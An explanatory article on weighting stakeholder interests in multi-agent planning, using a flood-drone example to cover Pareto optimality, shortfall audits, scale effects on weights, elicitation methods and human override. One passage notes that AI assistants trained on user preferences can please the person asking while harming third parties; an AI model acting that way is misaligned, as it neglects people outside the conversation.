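# Weighting stakeholder interests in multi-agent planning, with a human who can override and answer for the plan

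## Plans, stakeholders and weights: the basic ideas

Multi-agent planning is the part of artificial intelligence and robotics in which software works out in advance what several robots, vehicles or programs should do together. The software usually picks the plan that maximises or minimises a single number, such as the total distance flown or the time the last job finishes. The people affected seldom all want the same thing, so a plan that does well on that number may still serve some of them badly. One remedy is to score every plan from each party's point of view, state openly how much weight each party's score gets, and choose between plans using those weights. Doing this requires judgements about people, so the subject also covers the human who can stop or replace a plan and the human who has to answer for it.

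### What a planner does

LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006) describes a planning problem in terms of states, actions, an initial state and one or more goal states. A state is one complete situation that could arise. For delivery drones, it includes where every drone is, how much charge it has left and which parcels have arrived. An action changes the state, and the problem must include a rule that specifies how. In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. When nobody can predict the future states, a plan can instead specify an action for each state that might arise. The planner is whatever constructs the plan, and LaValle's definition includes both programs and humans working with pencil and paper.

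The remaining ingredient is a criterion for choosing a plan. A planner may look for any feasible plan, meaning one that reaches a goal, or for the feasible plan that does best on some measure. That measure is called the objective, and the planner tries to make it as large or as small as possible. LaValle writes that in many applications it is hard even to formulate the right objective. This can only get harder when several people have a stake in the plan.

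When a planner has both requirements and an objective, the requirements rule out some plans and the objective chooses among the rest. A rescue simulation in *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (2026) is one small example. With five locators, two rescuers and no objective, the planner returned an arbitrary plan that met the requirements. Adding a linear objective, and then a quadratic one, gave the rescuers progressively more direct paths to the emergency sites.

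A joint plan sets out what every agent does, including how the agents avoid getting in each other's way. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) define a joint plan of k steps for a group of agents J as a function Π: J → Seq_k, where Seq_k is the set of all sequences of k actions. This gives each agent its own list of k actions. Their example has two vehicles at a junction, each of which can move or wait. If exactly one moves, it crosses. If both move, they collide and neither gets across. Whether "move" is a good plan for one vehicle therefore depends on what the other does, so the two actions have to be judged together. Two vehicles with two actions each have four possible combinations at each step, and ten vehicles have 1,024.

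Some multi-agent planners let each agent plan alone and then merge the results into a joint plan, while others build a single shared plan piece by piece, as *A Flexible Coupling Approach to Multi-Agent Planning under Incomplete Information* (2015) describes. The method makes little difference to stakeholders, who are affected by the joint plan itself, so the joint plan is what should be scored.

### Agents and stakeholders

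An agent is a robot, vehicle or program that carries out part of a plan. A stakeholder is a person or group whose interests a plan affects, whether or not they own or use the system. The two are easy to confuse, partly because economists use "agent" to mean a person with interests of their own, as *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) does throughout.

The number of agents does not determine the number of stakeholders. One delivery drone can matter to the customer, the firm that owns it and everybody who lives under its flight path, while a hundred warehouse robots may all serve one company. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count humans and AI systems separately, and treat "many humans, one system" as a different problem from "one human, many systems". They let an institution count as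 a single stakeholder when its members are sufficiently aligned, but do not say how to tell when they are. The same condition applies to any group. For example, "the residents" of a village may include a household that needs insulin tonight and another that mostly wants news of relatives.

Research on multi-agent systems has tended to assume the easy case, in which all agents receive the same outcome and value it in the same way. This was by far the most common setting in the planning and learning work that Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) surveyed in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. They sort the field by whether the agents share one interest, pursue separate ones, or answer to somebody who wants a good overall result for everyone. They contrast the most common setting with one in which friends each send a program to negotiate a shared holiday. The friends all take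 the same trip, but the decision is hard because they value cost, beaches and museums differently.

People disagree about who counts as a stakeholder. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) gives a wide definition from management theory, which includes everyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it, and a narrow one, which includes only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. Under the narrow definition, the people of a flooded village could drop out of the calculation altogether, because a drone company can stay in business without them.

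Defining stakeholders only as the people a system affects has an odd result, which *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) illustrates with software that predicts reoffending. A legislator may have great power over the software but never feel its effects, and so would not be a stakeholder. A corrupt legislator, who is more likely to end up in front of a judge, might count as a more central stakeholder than an honest one. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) avoids this problem by also counting people with the power to influence decisions. For weighting interests, though, the narrower definition seems better. The unaffected legislator's authority over the system is a reason to give them a role with duties, but not a reason to add their interests to the sum.

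### The flood example

A river has flooded, and a planner has to route two drones. Three stakeholders have an interest in the result: a hospital (H), the residents of a cut-off village (R) and the drone operator (O), who bears the cost. The planner has found four joint plans, each specifying what both drones do. Each plan has a score from 0 to 100 for each stakeholder. Higher is better for that stakeholder, so a high score for the operator means a cheap plan.

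| Plan | Hospital (H) | Residents (R) | Operator (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 52 | 58 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 50 |

Each entry is a stakeholder score, a number that measures how well a plan serves one stakeholder on a stated scale. The technical literature calls it a utility. A single score may combine several concerns. In *SEED-SET* (2026), which generates test cases for a power-allocation system, the utility operator is assigned resilience and cost, the market operator is assigned only cost, and the policymaker and the community advocate are each assigned fairness and priority. Because one stakeholder can hold several objectives and several stakeholders can share the same ones, a list of objectives can't replace a list of stakeholders.

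A stakeholder weight is a number that sets how much one stakeholder's score counts when scores are combined. Weights are, by a common convention, never negative and add up to 1. Rădulescu and colleagues follow this convention for objectives. A combination rule is the formula that turns several scores into one ranking of plans, such as a weighted sum or a rule that ranks plans first by the score of the worst-off stakeholder. If somebody gradually raises the residents' weight, the planner may keep returning the same plan for a while and then change to another. The weight at which the plan changes is called a switch point.

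Scores and weights are different kinds of claim. The residents' score of 20 under Plan A estimates what that plan would do for the village, and better information could show it to be wrong. Their weight is a judgment about how much the village ought to matter, which no measurement will settle. Anyone who inflates a group's score because the group deserves more is presenting a judgment about its weight as an estimate of the plan's effects.

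### What efficiency can and cannot settle

Plan B scores higher than Plan D for every stakeholder, by 5 points for the hospital, 7 for the residents and 8 for the operator. As long as the scores are right, Plan D can be dropped, whatever anybody thinks about the relative importance of hospitals and villages.

No such argument works for the other three. Moving from B to A gains the hospital 30 points and the operator 22, but the residents lose 32. Moving from B to C gains the residents 38, but the hospital loses 20 and the operator 18. Moving from A to C gains the residents 70, but the hospital loses 50 and the operator 40. A, B and C are each Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available plan is better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and the set of all such plans is called the Pareto front.

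A Pareto-optimal plan need not be better for everyone than one that isn't. A and C are Pareto-optimal and D is not, but the residents do better under D than under A (45 against 20), and both the hospital and the operator do better under D than under C. Whether a plan counts as Pareto-optimal also depends on which plans the planner has found. Only B rules out D, so D would have been Pareto-optimal too if the planner had never found B.

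The Pareto criterion also "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues", as Sen (1999) writes in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Plan A passes the test just as B does, even though it leaves the village with a score of 20. Rosenfeld and Xu distinguish efficiency, which is about reaching the Pareto front, from equity, which is about which point on the front to prefer. Equity needs a value judgement, which economists traditionally assign to a "social planner", a real or imagined figure who sets the weights. Declining to set weights doesn't avoid that judgement, because a plain average gives everyone a weight of 1, which, as Rosenfeld and Xu point out, is already a position on how value should be distributed.

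### Three decisions

Someone has to decide whose interests count and how much, someone or something has to choose which plan the drones fly, and someone has to answer for the result. These responsibilities often fall to different people at different times, and much of the subject's difficulty comes from treating them as one.

Suppose a county emergency board sets the weights in March. The board is the weight-setter, the named body with authority to choose the weights and a duty to justify them. One night in November the planner returns Plan A, and a duty officer has ten minutes to let it go ahead or replace it with Plan B. The officer is the overseer, the person who watches the system at work and can override it. An override is a human act that replaces, changes or stops a plan the system has chosen. In December the village asks why it received so little. The officer had no say over the weights,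 and the board never saw that night's plans. Often there is no such board. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) object in *A Brief Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that engineers commonly tune the weights until the system's behaviour looks acceptable, and so make trade-offs that belong to others.

Being accountable means being obliged to explain a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. That requires more than having helped to cause the outcome. Parker and colleagues separate causal responsibility, where an agent's actions contributed to an outcome, from agentive responsibility, where the agent also knew that its actions would or could contribute. They hold that agentive responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, the kind that merits praise or blame, which they do not formalise because philosophers disagree so widely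 about its conditions. A drone can be causally responsible for an outcome even if no one has identified a person to hold to account. A responsibility gap arises when a harm occurs and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible. Work on meaningful human control tries to close such gaps.

### Where the subject comes from

The oldest strand is welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether one arrangement is better than another for a society. Sen traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who in the late eighteenth century proposed adding up everyone's utility. Economists largely worked in that tradition until the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. That left them with little except the Pareto test. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson looked for a further criterion, and Kenneth Arrow then proved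 that no procedure based only on people's rankings of the options can satisfy even a short list of mild conditions. In the flood table, adding a weighted hospital score to a weighted village score makes the kind of comparison Robbins rejected, so anyone who does it needs to explain why the two scales are comparable.

Multi-criteria decision analysis scores options on several criteria and weights the criteria. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies it to clinic appointments. The weights come from language models that play the different stakeholders, see one another's numbers and revise their own over several rounds. The paper warns that agreement among the models proves little, since models that agree may still ignore the state of the clinic or lose the priorities of the roles they were given.

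Multi-objective planning brought the same idea into robotics. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), each stretch of a robot's route has several costs, each cost is totalled along the route, and "an external decision maker" supplies the weights. The method requires only the weights from that person and doesn't address who they are or what gives them the right to choose.

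Research on human oversight starts instead with the people in charge of a system. Critch and Krueger, whose main concern is human extinction, name three abilities that people need when they delegate to AI: to understand what a system will do, to tell it what to do, and to keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. The list is just as useful for two drones. A stop button gives a person enough control to cancel Plan A, but it does not provide the understanding needed to choose a replacement. To choose B over C, the person needs some idea of how each plan would affect the hospital and the village.

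## Finding out whom a single objective favours

A planner told to minimise cost picks Plan A for the flood, because A has the operator's highest score, 80. This can happen without anyone at the drone company wishing the village harm or even thinking about it. We can see the village's score of 20 only because somebody worked out all three columns of the table. A planner that minimises cost needs only the operator's column, so it could run for years before anyone filled in the other two.

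### How an objective comes to favour someone

The plainest way a single objective favours some people is by leaving out the interests of others. An omitted interest can affect the choice only by luck, and such omissions happen even in careful work. In *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021) ask how regulators should allocate airspace among drones. The most common welfare measure they describe is the total value of the allocation to all operators, which excludes people on the ground. Those people's interests in noise and privacy enter, if at all, as limits that politicians impose on the system. The limits do protect them, but among plans that meet the limits, being quieter doesn't improve a plan's score.

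An objective that includes everybody can still favour some people over others if it simply adds up their interests. *A Polynomial-time Decentralised Algorithm for Coordinated Management of Multiple Intersections* (Iwase, Stein and colleagues, 2022) studies software that gives each self-driving car a time slot at every intersection on its route. The objective is the total delay, D = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K, where D_k is the time car k spends waiting. In an example with four cars, the best plan makes the first car wait for one time step while the other three drive through, for a total delay of 1. A worse plan lets the first car through and makes the other three brake, for a total of 3. One car waiting is surely better than three, but if the same commuter is always in the first car, that commuter waits every morning while the total delay stays low.

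To measure this unevenness, Iwase and colleagues use the Gini index, which is 0 when every car waits equally long and approaches 1 when one car out of many does all the waiting. Their formula gives 0.75 for the better plan in the example and 0.25 for the worse one. They also simulated traffic from vehicle movements recorded around 24 intersections in Athens, with 20 or 30 cars and 300 runs per setting, leaving out runs in which no cars got in each other's way. When 20 cars each chose their own slots, the best version of the algorithm came within 2.6% of the lowest possible total delay. Conventional management of one intersection at a time did about 41 percentage points worse. When the intersections chose the slots, total delay was higher but the waiting was significantly more even. They write that minimising total delay "can cause unfair allocations". The Gini index doesn't show which drivers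 wait, so somebody has to look at the routes to find out.

A total can also fall while the burden shifts between parties. In *Fairness in Slot Allocation*, Makhtoumi (2020) imagines that bad weather closes one of two arrival runways at Istanbul Airport, with nine Turkish Airlines flights and five Pegasus flights due between 09:00 and 09:18. The usual rule gives each flight a five-minute slot. Makhtoumi's alternative varies the slot length by aircraft, since some need more distance from the one in front.

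| | Equal slots | Fitted slots |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines, 9 flights | 242 min | 122 min |
| Pegasus, 5 flights | 87 min | 38 min |
| Total delay | 329 min | 160 min |

Both airlines gain from fitted slots, so neither has a reason to prefer equal slots. It is harder to tell whether fitted slots treat the airlines more equally, because the average Turkish flight's extra wait compared with the average Pegasus flight falls from 9.5 minutes to 6, but the Turkish share of total delay rises from 74% to 76%. The schedule is invented, so these results don't show how the two airlines fare at the real airport, but they do show why an auditor should publish the minutes of delay for each party along with any index computed from them.

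Minutes of delay are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and a proxy favours whoever's interest it tracks best. Suppose the flood planner counted parcels delivered per hour. The hospital is close and takes large consignments, while the village is far away and needs a few small ones, so the count would rank plans much as the hospital would. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) describes the same effect in AI assistants trained on human preferences. A user's satisfaction is decent evidence of how well an answer serves that user, but much weaker evidence of how it affects third parties, future users or public safety, so an answer can please the person who asked while harming someone outside the conversation.

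Priority rules determine who gets what, though people may not think of them as objectives because they optimise nothing. European Union rules from 2021 provide for free reservations of drone airspace on a first-come, first-served basis. Seuken and colleagues interviewed ten stakeholders from regulators, public bodies and companies, some of whom considered such a rule fair because every operator has the same chance to be first. In practice the chances differ, because a surveyor who could fly at any hour of the day can book far ahead, whereas a food delivery firm learns of its flights shortly before take-off. If the surveyor already holds the airspace, an urgent delivery can't have it, even though moving the survey would have caused almost no inconvenience. Once airspace gets scarce, every operator also has a reason to reserve as much of it as possible, as early as possible.

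These predictions are based on incentives. The skies were not yet crowded when Seuken and colleagues wrote, and they measured no outcomes. An auction, the obvious alternative, also favours some operators, namely those with money. The people Seuken and colleagues spoke to agreed that emergency services and police should always go first. That would help the flood drones if someone classifies delivering parcels to a cut-off village as an emergency.

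Finally, the party that commissions a system usually writes its objective. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) examine a case in which a client hires a wealth manager, who legally owes the client loyalty. The manager then instructs an AI system that recommends a portfolio and a level of service. The level of service affects both the client's fees and the manager's staff costs.

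Kurz and colleagues think that requiring an objective that includes only the client's interests would merely move the problem, because the manager would still decide which services exist and which options the system compares, and a reviewer would see no trade-off there. They prefer to put both interests in the objective, each with its own score, and to make somebody justify the weight between them. The argument also applies to drones, since a firm that promised to ignore its own costs when choosing a plan would still have decided how many drones to buy.

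### Auditing a plan

Whatever the cause, somebody does much worse under the chosen plan than they could have done under another, and an auditor can look for that directly.

1. List everyone the plan affects, beginning with those who have no place in the objective.
2. Score the chosen plan for each of them.
3. For each party in turn, find the feasible plan that is best for that party alone.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3. The difference is that party's shortfall.

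If u_i(p) is stakeholder i's score under plan p and F is the set of feasible plans, stakeholder i's shortfall under p is max_{q ∈ F} u_i(q) − u_i(p). For the flood, the best available scores are 90 for the hospital (Plan A), 90 for the residents (Plan C) and 80 for the operator (Plan A).

| Plan | Hospital's shortfall | Residents' shortfall | Operator's shortfall | Unweighted sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
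| A | 0 | 70 | 0 | 190 |
| B | 30 | 38 | 22 | 170 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 40 | 170 |
| D | 35 | 45 | 30 | 150 |

Under Plan A, the hospital and the operator get everything they could have got, and the residents bear the entire shortfall. This doesn't prove the plan wrong, since the hospital's best plan differs from the residents' and any choice leaves somebody short. But given the 70, whoever chose Plan A owes the village an explanation.

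Step 3 takes the most computation because it runs the planner again for each party, with that party's score as the objective. Reusing the plans already produced takes less computation but can understate a party's shortfall. For example, a planner built to minimise cost might never have found Plan C. The residents' best plan would then have appeared to be B, and their shortfall under A would have appeared to be 32.

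The scores should stay beside the shortfalls, because a small shortfall can hide a low score. If a second village were so remote that no plan scored above 15 for it, its shortfall could never exceed 15, even though it did worse than anybody else under every plan. The shortfalls also should not be added up to rank the plans. The three best scores sum to 260, so each plan's total shortfall is 260 minus its unweighted sum, and ranking by either gives the same order.

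That sum picks Plan A, as minimising cost did. Equal weights produce the operator's favourite plan here because the hospital wants the same thing as the operator, while the residents want something else. If the operator is taken off the list, Plan C wins with 130, against 112 for B and 110 for A. C also wins if the hospital is taken off instead, or if everyone stays on the list and the village is entered as two stakeholders with the same scores, such as the household that needs insulin and everybody else. Equal weights give each entry equal influence, so whoever draws up the list has a good deal of power over the result.

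Kurz and colleagues found the same effect among the interests of one client. They scored three portfolios for return and for liquidity, meaning how much money the client can withdraw quickly, and multiplied the two scores. The middle portfolio won with 6 × 6 = 36. When they counted liquidity twice, without changing any of the scores, the most liquid portfolio won with 3 × 9 × 9 = 243, against 216 for the middle one.

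### What the audit can miss

Kurz and colleagues' main simulation includes a table of shortfalls in euros. It has four invented clients, each in two versions with different debts, and uses real exchange rates and government bond yields. For each client, the software maximised a weighted sum of the client's score and the manager's score. They then compared the software's choice with the best option for the client.

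| Client's situation | Client's weight | Client's shortfall | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a business | 0.95 | €0 | €0 |
| Retirement | 0.90 | €1,190 | €3,062 |
| Debt in a foreign currency | 0.85 | €2,264 | €10,381 |
| Concentrated holdings | 0.98 | €1,178 | €6,656 |

The figures were identical in both versions of each client, so the client's interests came second in six of the eight cases. In each of those six, the client got the portfolio they would have chosen but a more elaborate service. Even a client weight of 0.98 cost the client €1,178, partly because the two scores use different scales.

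Kurz and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors into the instructions. When they left out the client's debt, two of the eight recommendations would have left the client short of cash. When they left out the manager's costs and staffing limits, two needed more supervision than the manager could supply. Changing the client's weight to 0.35 altered four recommendations, all of which still satisfied every constraint. In each case the software optimised exactly what it received, so testing whether it followed instructions would not have revealed the error. The altered weight is the most worrying error because checking the constraints would not have revealed it either, though it might have been noticed if the client's shortfall was larger than the agreed weight would produce.

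Constraints can also hide a shortfall. In another of their examples, one service is worth 1 to the client and ¼ to the manager, and a second is worth ¾ to the client and ½ to the manager. A rule that the manager must always get at least ½ removes the first service before any weighing. The client's shortfall is then zero when measured against the remaining service, but ¼ when measured against both. An auditor must therefore decide which constraints define "feasible" in step 3. Constraints that stop drones colliding obviously belong. A constraint meant to protect one party's income is part of what the audit is supposed to examine, so it should be removed for the comparison unless the service can't run without it.

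The scores are also forecasts, and the parties may not share the risk that the forecasts are wrong. When Kurz and colleagues replaced the predicted exchange rates and yields with those of 2022, the average client ended up €77,967 worse off than with a reference service that held cash, while the manager ended up €8,816 better off. They kept their invented growth figures, so the amounts are a poor guide to real clients' results. But the asymmetry comes from their formula for the manager's income, which has no term for the market. A table of expected scores would not show that one party carries all the risk. For the flood, an auditor could rescore each plan assuming the wind picks up or the river rises further, and see whose scores change.

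### Whether one number can be enough

Nothing so far rules out the view that the objectives were badly chosen and that a better single number would have worked. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have debated this in general terms. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including language and social intelligence. Their subject is the origin of intelligence rather than how to divide the use of two drones, but they also claim that a scalar reward (a single number) can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They prefer one general method to a collection of special ones, arguing that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

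A simple argument supports their view in planning. The drones will fly only one plan. If the weight-setter can rank the four plans from best to worst, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 express that ranking, whatever went into it. This works even for a rule that puts the village first and uses the hospital only to break ties. With whole-number scores from 0 to 100, the formula 101 × R + H reproduces that rule exactly.

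Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar rewards can't express everything, since a rule with absolute priorities has no scalar equivalent. This is correct when scores can take any value on a continuous scale, but a planner that rounds its scores can avoid the problem with a formula like the one above. They also object that a weighted sum can never select certain Pareto-optimal compromises, whatever the weights. Kurz and colleagues give an example with two parties and three options, worth (1, ¼), (¼, 1) and (⅗, ⅗). The compromise scores 0.6 at every weight, and one of the other two always scores at least 0.625. Ranking the options by the lower of their two scores selects the compromise, with 0.6 against 0.25 for each of the others. That lower score is also a single number, so the objection applies to weighted sums but not to all scalars.

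The objection applies more strongly to systems that add up rewards received at each step. Suppose the village gains 10 at the first step and the hospital gains 10 at the second. The reward at each step is the lower of the two gains, which is 0, so the total is 0 even though both parties finish with 10. The designer can avoid this by giving the whole reward at the end, but the system then gets no feedback before that point.

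Two later papers examine which goals a reward can represent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes up the older claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, and sets out the conditions under which it holds. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), accepting the claim means giving up goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. An emergency board, for example, might be unable to say whether the hospital's need is greater than, less than or equal to the village's. The planner will still need the board to choose, but any reward function the board supplies will imply a firmer view than its members hold.

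Zhou and colleagues put the conditions more practically: a single number is appropriate when the objectives can be measured, share a common scale, stay stable from one context to the next and can legitimately be traded off against each other. The objectives for a hundred robots in one company's warehouse probably meet all four conditions. Those in the flood case may well fail the last, if the board thinks no saving for the operator could make up for a missed insulin delivery.

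Even if Silver and colleagues are right and somebody finds a number that ranks plans exactly as the board would, the village still can't do much with it. Plans B and C both have an unweighted sum of 170, but the residents score 52 under one and 90 under the other, so nobody can tell from the total which plan the village got. Vamplew and colleagues make a similar point about explanations. A system with one objective can report the situation it perceived and that its action had the highest reward. A system that keeps its objectives separate can also report what it traded for what, and what would have happened under a different trade-off. It can respond to a successful complaint faster, too, because it has learned about each objective separately and can switch plans almost as soon as somebody changes the weights, whereas a system trained only on the total has to learn again.

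For weighting stakeholders, whether the people affected can inspect and contest a set of priorities matters more than whether one number can express it. Planners can still use scalars. Kurz and colleagues choose by a weighted sum, but they keep the client's and the manager's scores separate through every calculation and combine them only to make the choice. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a single reward makes inspection harder if it is all the system ever receives. Separate scores don't help a stakeholder who was left out, however. If a planner kept careful records only for the hospital and the operator, they could show every trade-off between those two but would contain nothing about the residents' interests for the residents to contest.

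## Scoring each stakeholder's interest on a comparable scale

To give Plan B a score such as 52 for the residents of a flooded village, someone has to decide which effects on the village to include, predict them for that plan and convert them into points. These choices can change which plan ranks first.

### From an interest to a number

An attribute is a measurable feature of an outcome that a stakeholder cares about. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* derives attributes from a tree of objectives for an automated car. It gives possible measures for each objective and a utility function that each stakeholder can adapt. Suppose the flood residents choose two attributes: how long the insulin takes to arrive and what share of households get drinking water.

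Each attribute then needs a worst and a best level. Insulin delivered after 24 hours might score 0 and insulin delivered after 4 hours 100, with 5 points per hour saved. Water might score 0 if no household gets any and 100 if they all do. Giving every hour the same number of points is convenient but probably wrong for insulin, because a few hours' delay may make no difference at one point and be fatal at another. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) points out that an S-shaped curve often describes such preferences better. The curve is nearly flat where the result is already good enough or still useless, and steep in between.

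The last step is to find out how the residents would trade one attribute against the other. If they think the full improvement in insulin is worth four times the full improvement in water, the weights are 0.8 for insulin and 0.2 for water. Plan B delivers insulin after 14 hours (50 points) and water to 60% of households (60 points), so it scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 52. Plan A also delivers water to 60% of households, but insulin arrives after 22 hours (10 points), so it scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20.

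These are attribute weights within one stakeholder's score. They work mathematically like stakeholder weights, but different people should set the two kinds. The residents know best how important insulin is compared with water, while the emergency board has the authority to decide how much weight the village gets compared with the hospital.

### Asking people for their trade-offs

The quickest method is direct rating, in which people put a number on the importance of each attribute. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, had 19 experts, most of them co-authors of the paper, rate 21 possible harms and benefits. Each expert could use any scale, so the researchers rescaled each person's points to total 100. Direct rating works for long lists like this one, but the question usually leaves out amounts. People can't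 sensibly say how important delivery time is without knowing whether ten minutes or twenty hours are at stake.

In swing weighting, people see how far each attribute could move from its worst level to its best, and rank these moves, or swings, by how much they would value them. They give the top swing 100 points and score the others relative to it. The residents might give 100 points to getting insulin after 4 hours instead of 24, and 25 to water for every household instead of none. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the drones could never deliver insulin in under 20 hours, the same residents should give the insulin swing fewer points, even though they need insulin just as much.

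In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between whole outcomes that differ in several attributes at once, and analysts use a statistical model to infer the weights from these choices instead of asking for them directly. The list of attributes has to be short, because choosing between options with too many attributes is mentally taxing. For this reason, the European project described in *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* used choice experiments for a core set of health outcomes and swing weighting for the full set. The project preferred both methods to rating each criterion separately, because they force people to make trade-offs and take account of the whole range of possible performance.

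Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, had 459 Dutch adults with diabetes evaluate glucose monitors using both a discrete choice experiment and swing weighting. Half did the choice experiment first. The monitors were described by seven attributes, such as precision, monthly cost and the number of finger pricks a day. Participants found the choice experiment easier to understand and to answer, although swing weighting has a reputation as the simpler method, as *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* notes. Cost and precision ranked highest with both methods, but the most important attribute had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times in swing weighting.

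Whichello and colleagues conclude that the choice experiment was more informative. They may be right, but a wide spread of weights isn't evidence of accuracy. In swing weighting, people may hand out points too evenly, and in a choice experiment they may simplify a complicated choice by looking only at price. Whichello and colleagues compared the weights and the ease of answering, but not how well either set of weights predicted which monitor people later bought. For one village, swing weighting is probably the practical option, because a few dozen residents can discuss their points in an afternoon. A choice experiment makes more sense for a public too large to gather in a room.

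### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

Suppose the board gives the residents a weight of 0.45 and the hospital and the operator 0.275 each. Plan C wins on the scales used so far. Now suppose an analyst records the residents' scores from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100 but keeps the weights the same.

| Plan | Residents, 0–100 | Weighted sum | Residents, 0–50 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
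| A | 20 | 55.75 | 10 | **51.25** |
| B | 52 | 55.85 | 26 | 44.15 |
| C | 90 | **62.50** | 45 | 42.25 |
| D | 45 | 49.13 | 22.5 | 39.00 |

Plan A now wins, although nothing has changed in the village and the board still has 0.45 in its minutes. On the shorter scale, 0.45 does the work that about 0.29 did before. To get the old ranking back, the board would have to raise the residents' weight to about 0.62. (Adding the same number of points to every residents' score would change nothing, because every plan's sum would rise equally.)

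The same thing can happen when analysts stretch each party's scale so that the worst available plan scores 0 and the best scores 100, a common step that looks neutral. In the flood, Plan A then scores 100 for the hospital, 0 for the residents and 100 for the operator, and Plan C scores the reverse. With the board's weights, A beats C by 55 to 45. The stretched scores also depend on which plans the planner has found, so one new plan can change the scores of all the old ones. It is safer to fix the worst and best levels before the planner runs and to record them next to the weights.

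Weights can misrepresent a stakeholder's preferences when they multiply quantities in different units, as Wohlrab and Garlan's own example shows. They use the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred). A stakeholder rates their preference for safety at 7 over speed and 9 over saving energy, which gives weights of about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for speed and energy. Wohlrab and Garlan then suggest multiplying these weights by the expected number of collisions, the number of timesteps and the watt-hours consumed, and adding the results. One collision adds 0.8 to the sum, the same as eight timesteps. A robot minimising the sum would therefore accept a guaranteed collision to finish nine timesteps sooner, even though the stakeholder "very strongly" preferred safety to speed. The method's consistency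 check doesn't detect this problem, because the stakeholder's answers pass with a ratio of 0.01 against a limit of 0.10. Wohlrab and Garlan do say that someone still has to work out which levels of each attribute are good enough and which are insufficient.

### A choice experiment on automated cars

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) wanted a formula that an automated car could use when every option does some harm. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and kept the data of 87 after attention checks. Each participant faced 24 choices from a pool of 30. Each choice offered two actions by the car, or neither, and described the results by six attributes. One attribute, "fair innings", is the idea that younger people have a stronger claim to protection because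 they have lived fewer years. The researchers kept critical choices, which involved serious injury or death, separate from non-critical ones, which involved minor injury at most, because physical harm would have outweighed everything else.

The researchers analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model. Each option's value V is the sum of the weights for its attribute levels. The probability that somebody picks option A is

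P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(N)),

where V(N) is a constant for choosing neither. Software then searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences in V matter. If A's value is 1 higher than B's, people are about 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B.

| Attribute | Weights, critical choices | Weights, non-critical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury +0.45; death −0.70 | none +1.09; minor injury −0.03* |
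| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 | severe trauma −1.99 |
| Victim's responsibility | partial −1.40; none −1.89; pushed −1.47 | none −0.72; pushed −0.91 |
| Fair innings | aged 50–70 −0.33*; 20–49 −1.77; child −1.30 | from −0.48 to −0.80 (child) |
| Car's breach of law | minor −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 | minor −0.58; moderate −0.65; severe −0.99 |
| Environmental harm | low +0.49*; moderate −0.41*; high −0.60 | moderate −0.54; high −1.00 |

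*Not statistically significant.

If two critical options differ only in that one involves a severe breach of traffic law and the other high environmental harm, their values differ by 1.87 − 0.60 = 1.27. The model therefore predicts that 78% of people who pick one of the two will accept the environmental harm.

Other comparisons make less sense. The gap between severe injury and death is 1.15, smaller than the 1.87 for a severe breach of law. Taken literally, this means a car that kills someone without breaking the law scores better than one that runs a red light and severely injures someone. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and only 13% said the same of legality. Gros and colleagues' rule that puts physical harm first doesn't change this ranking, because it only separates critical from non-critical outcomes, and severe injury and death are both critical.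 A minor breach also has a worse weight than a moderate one.

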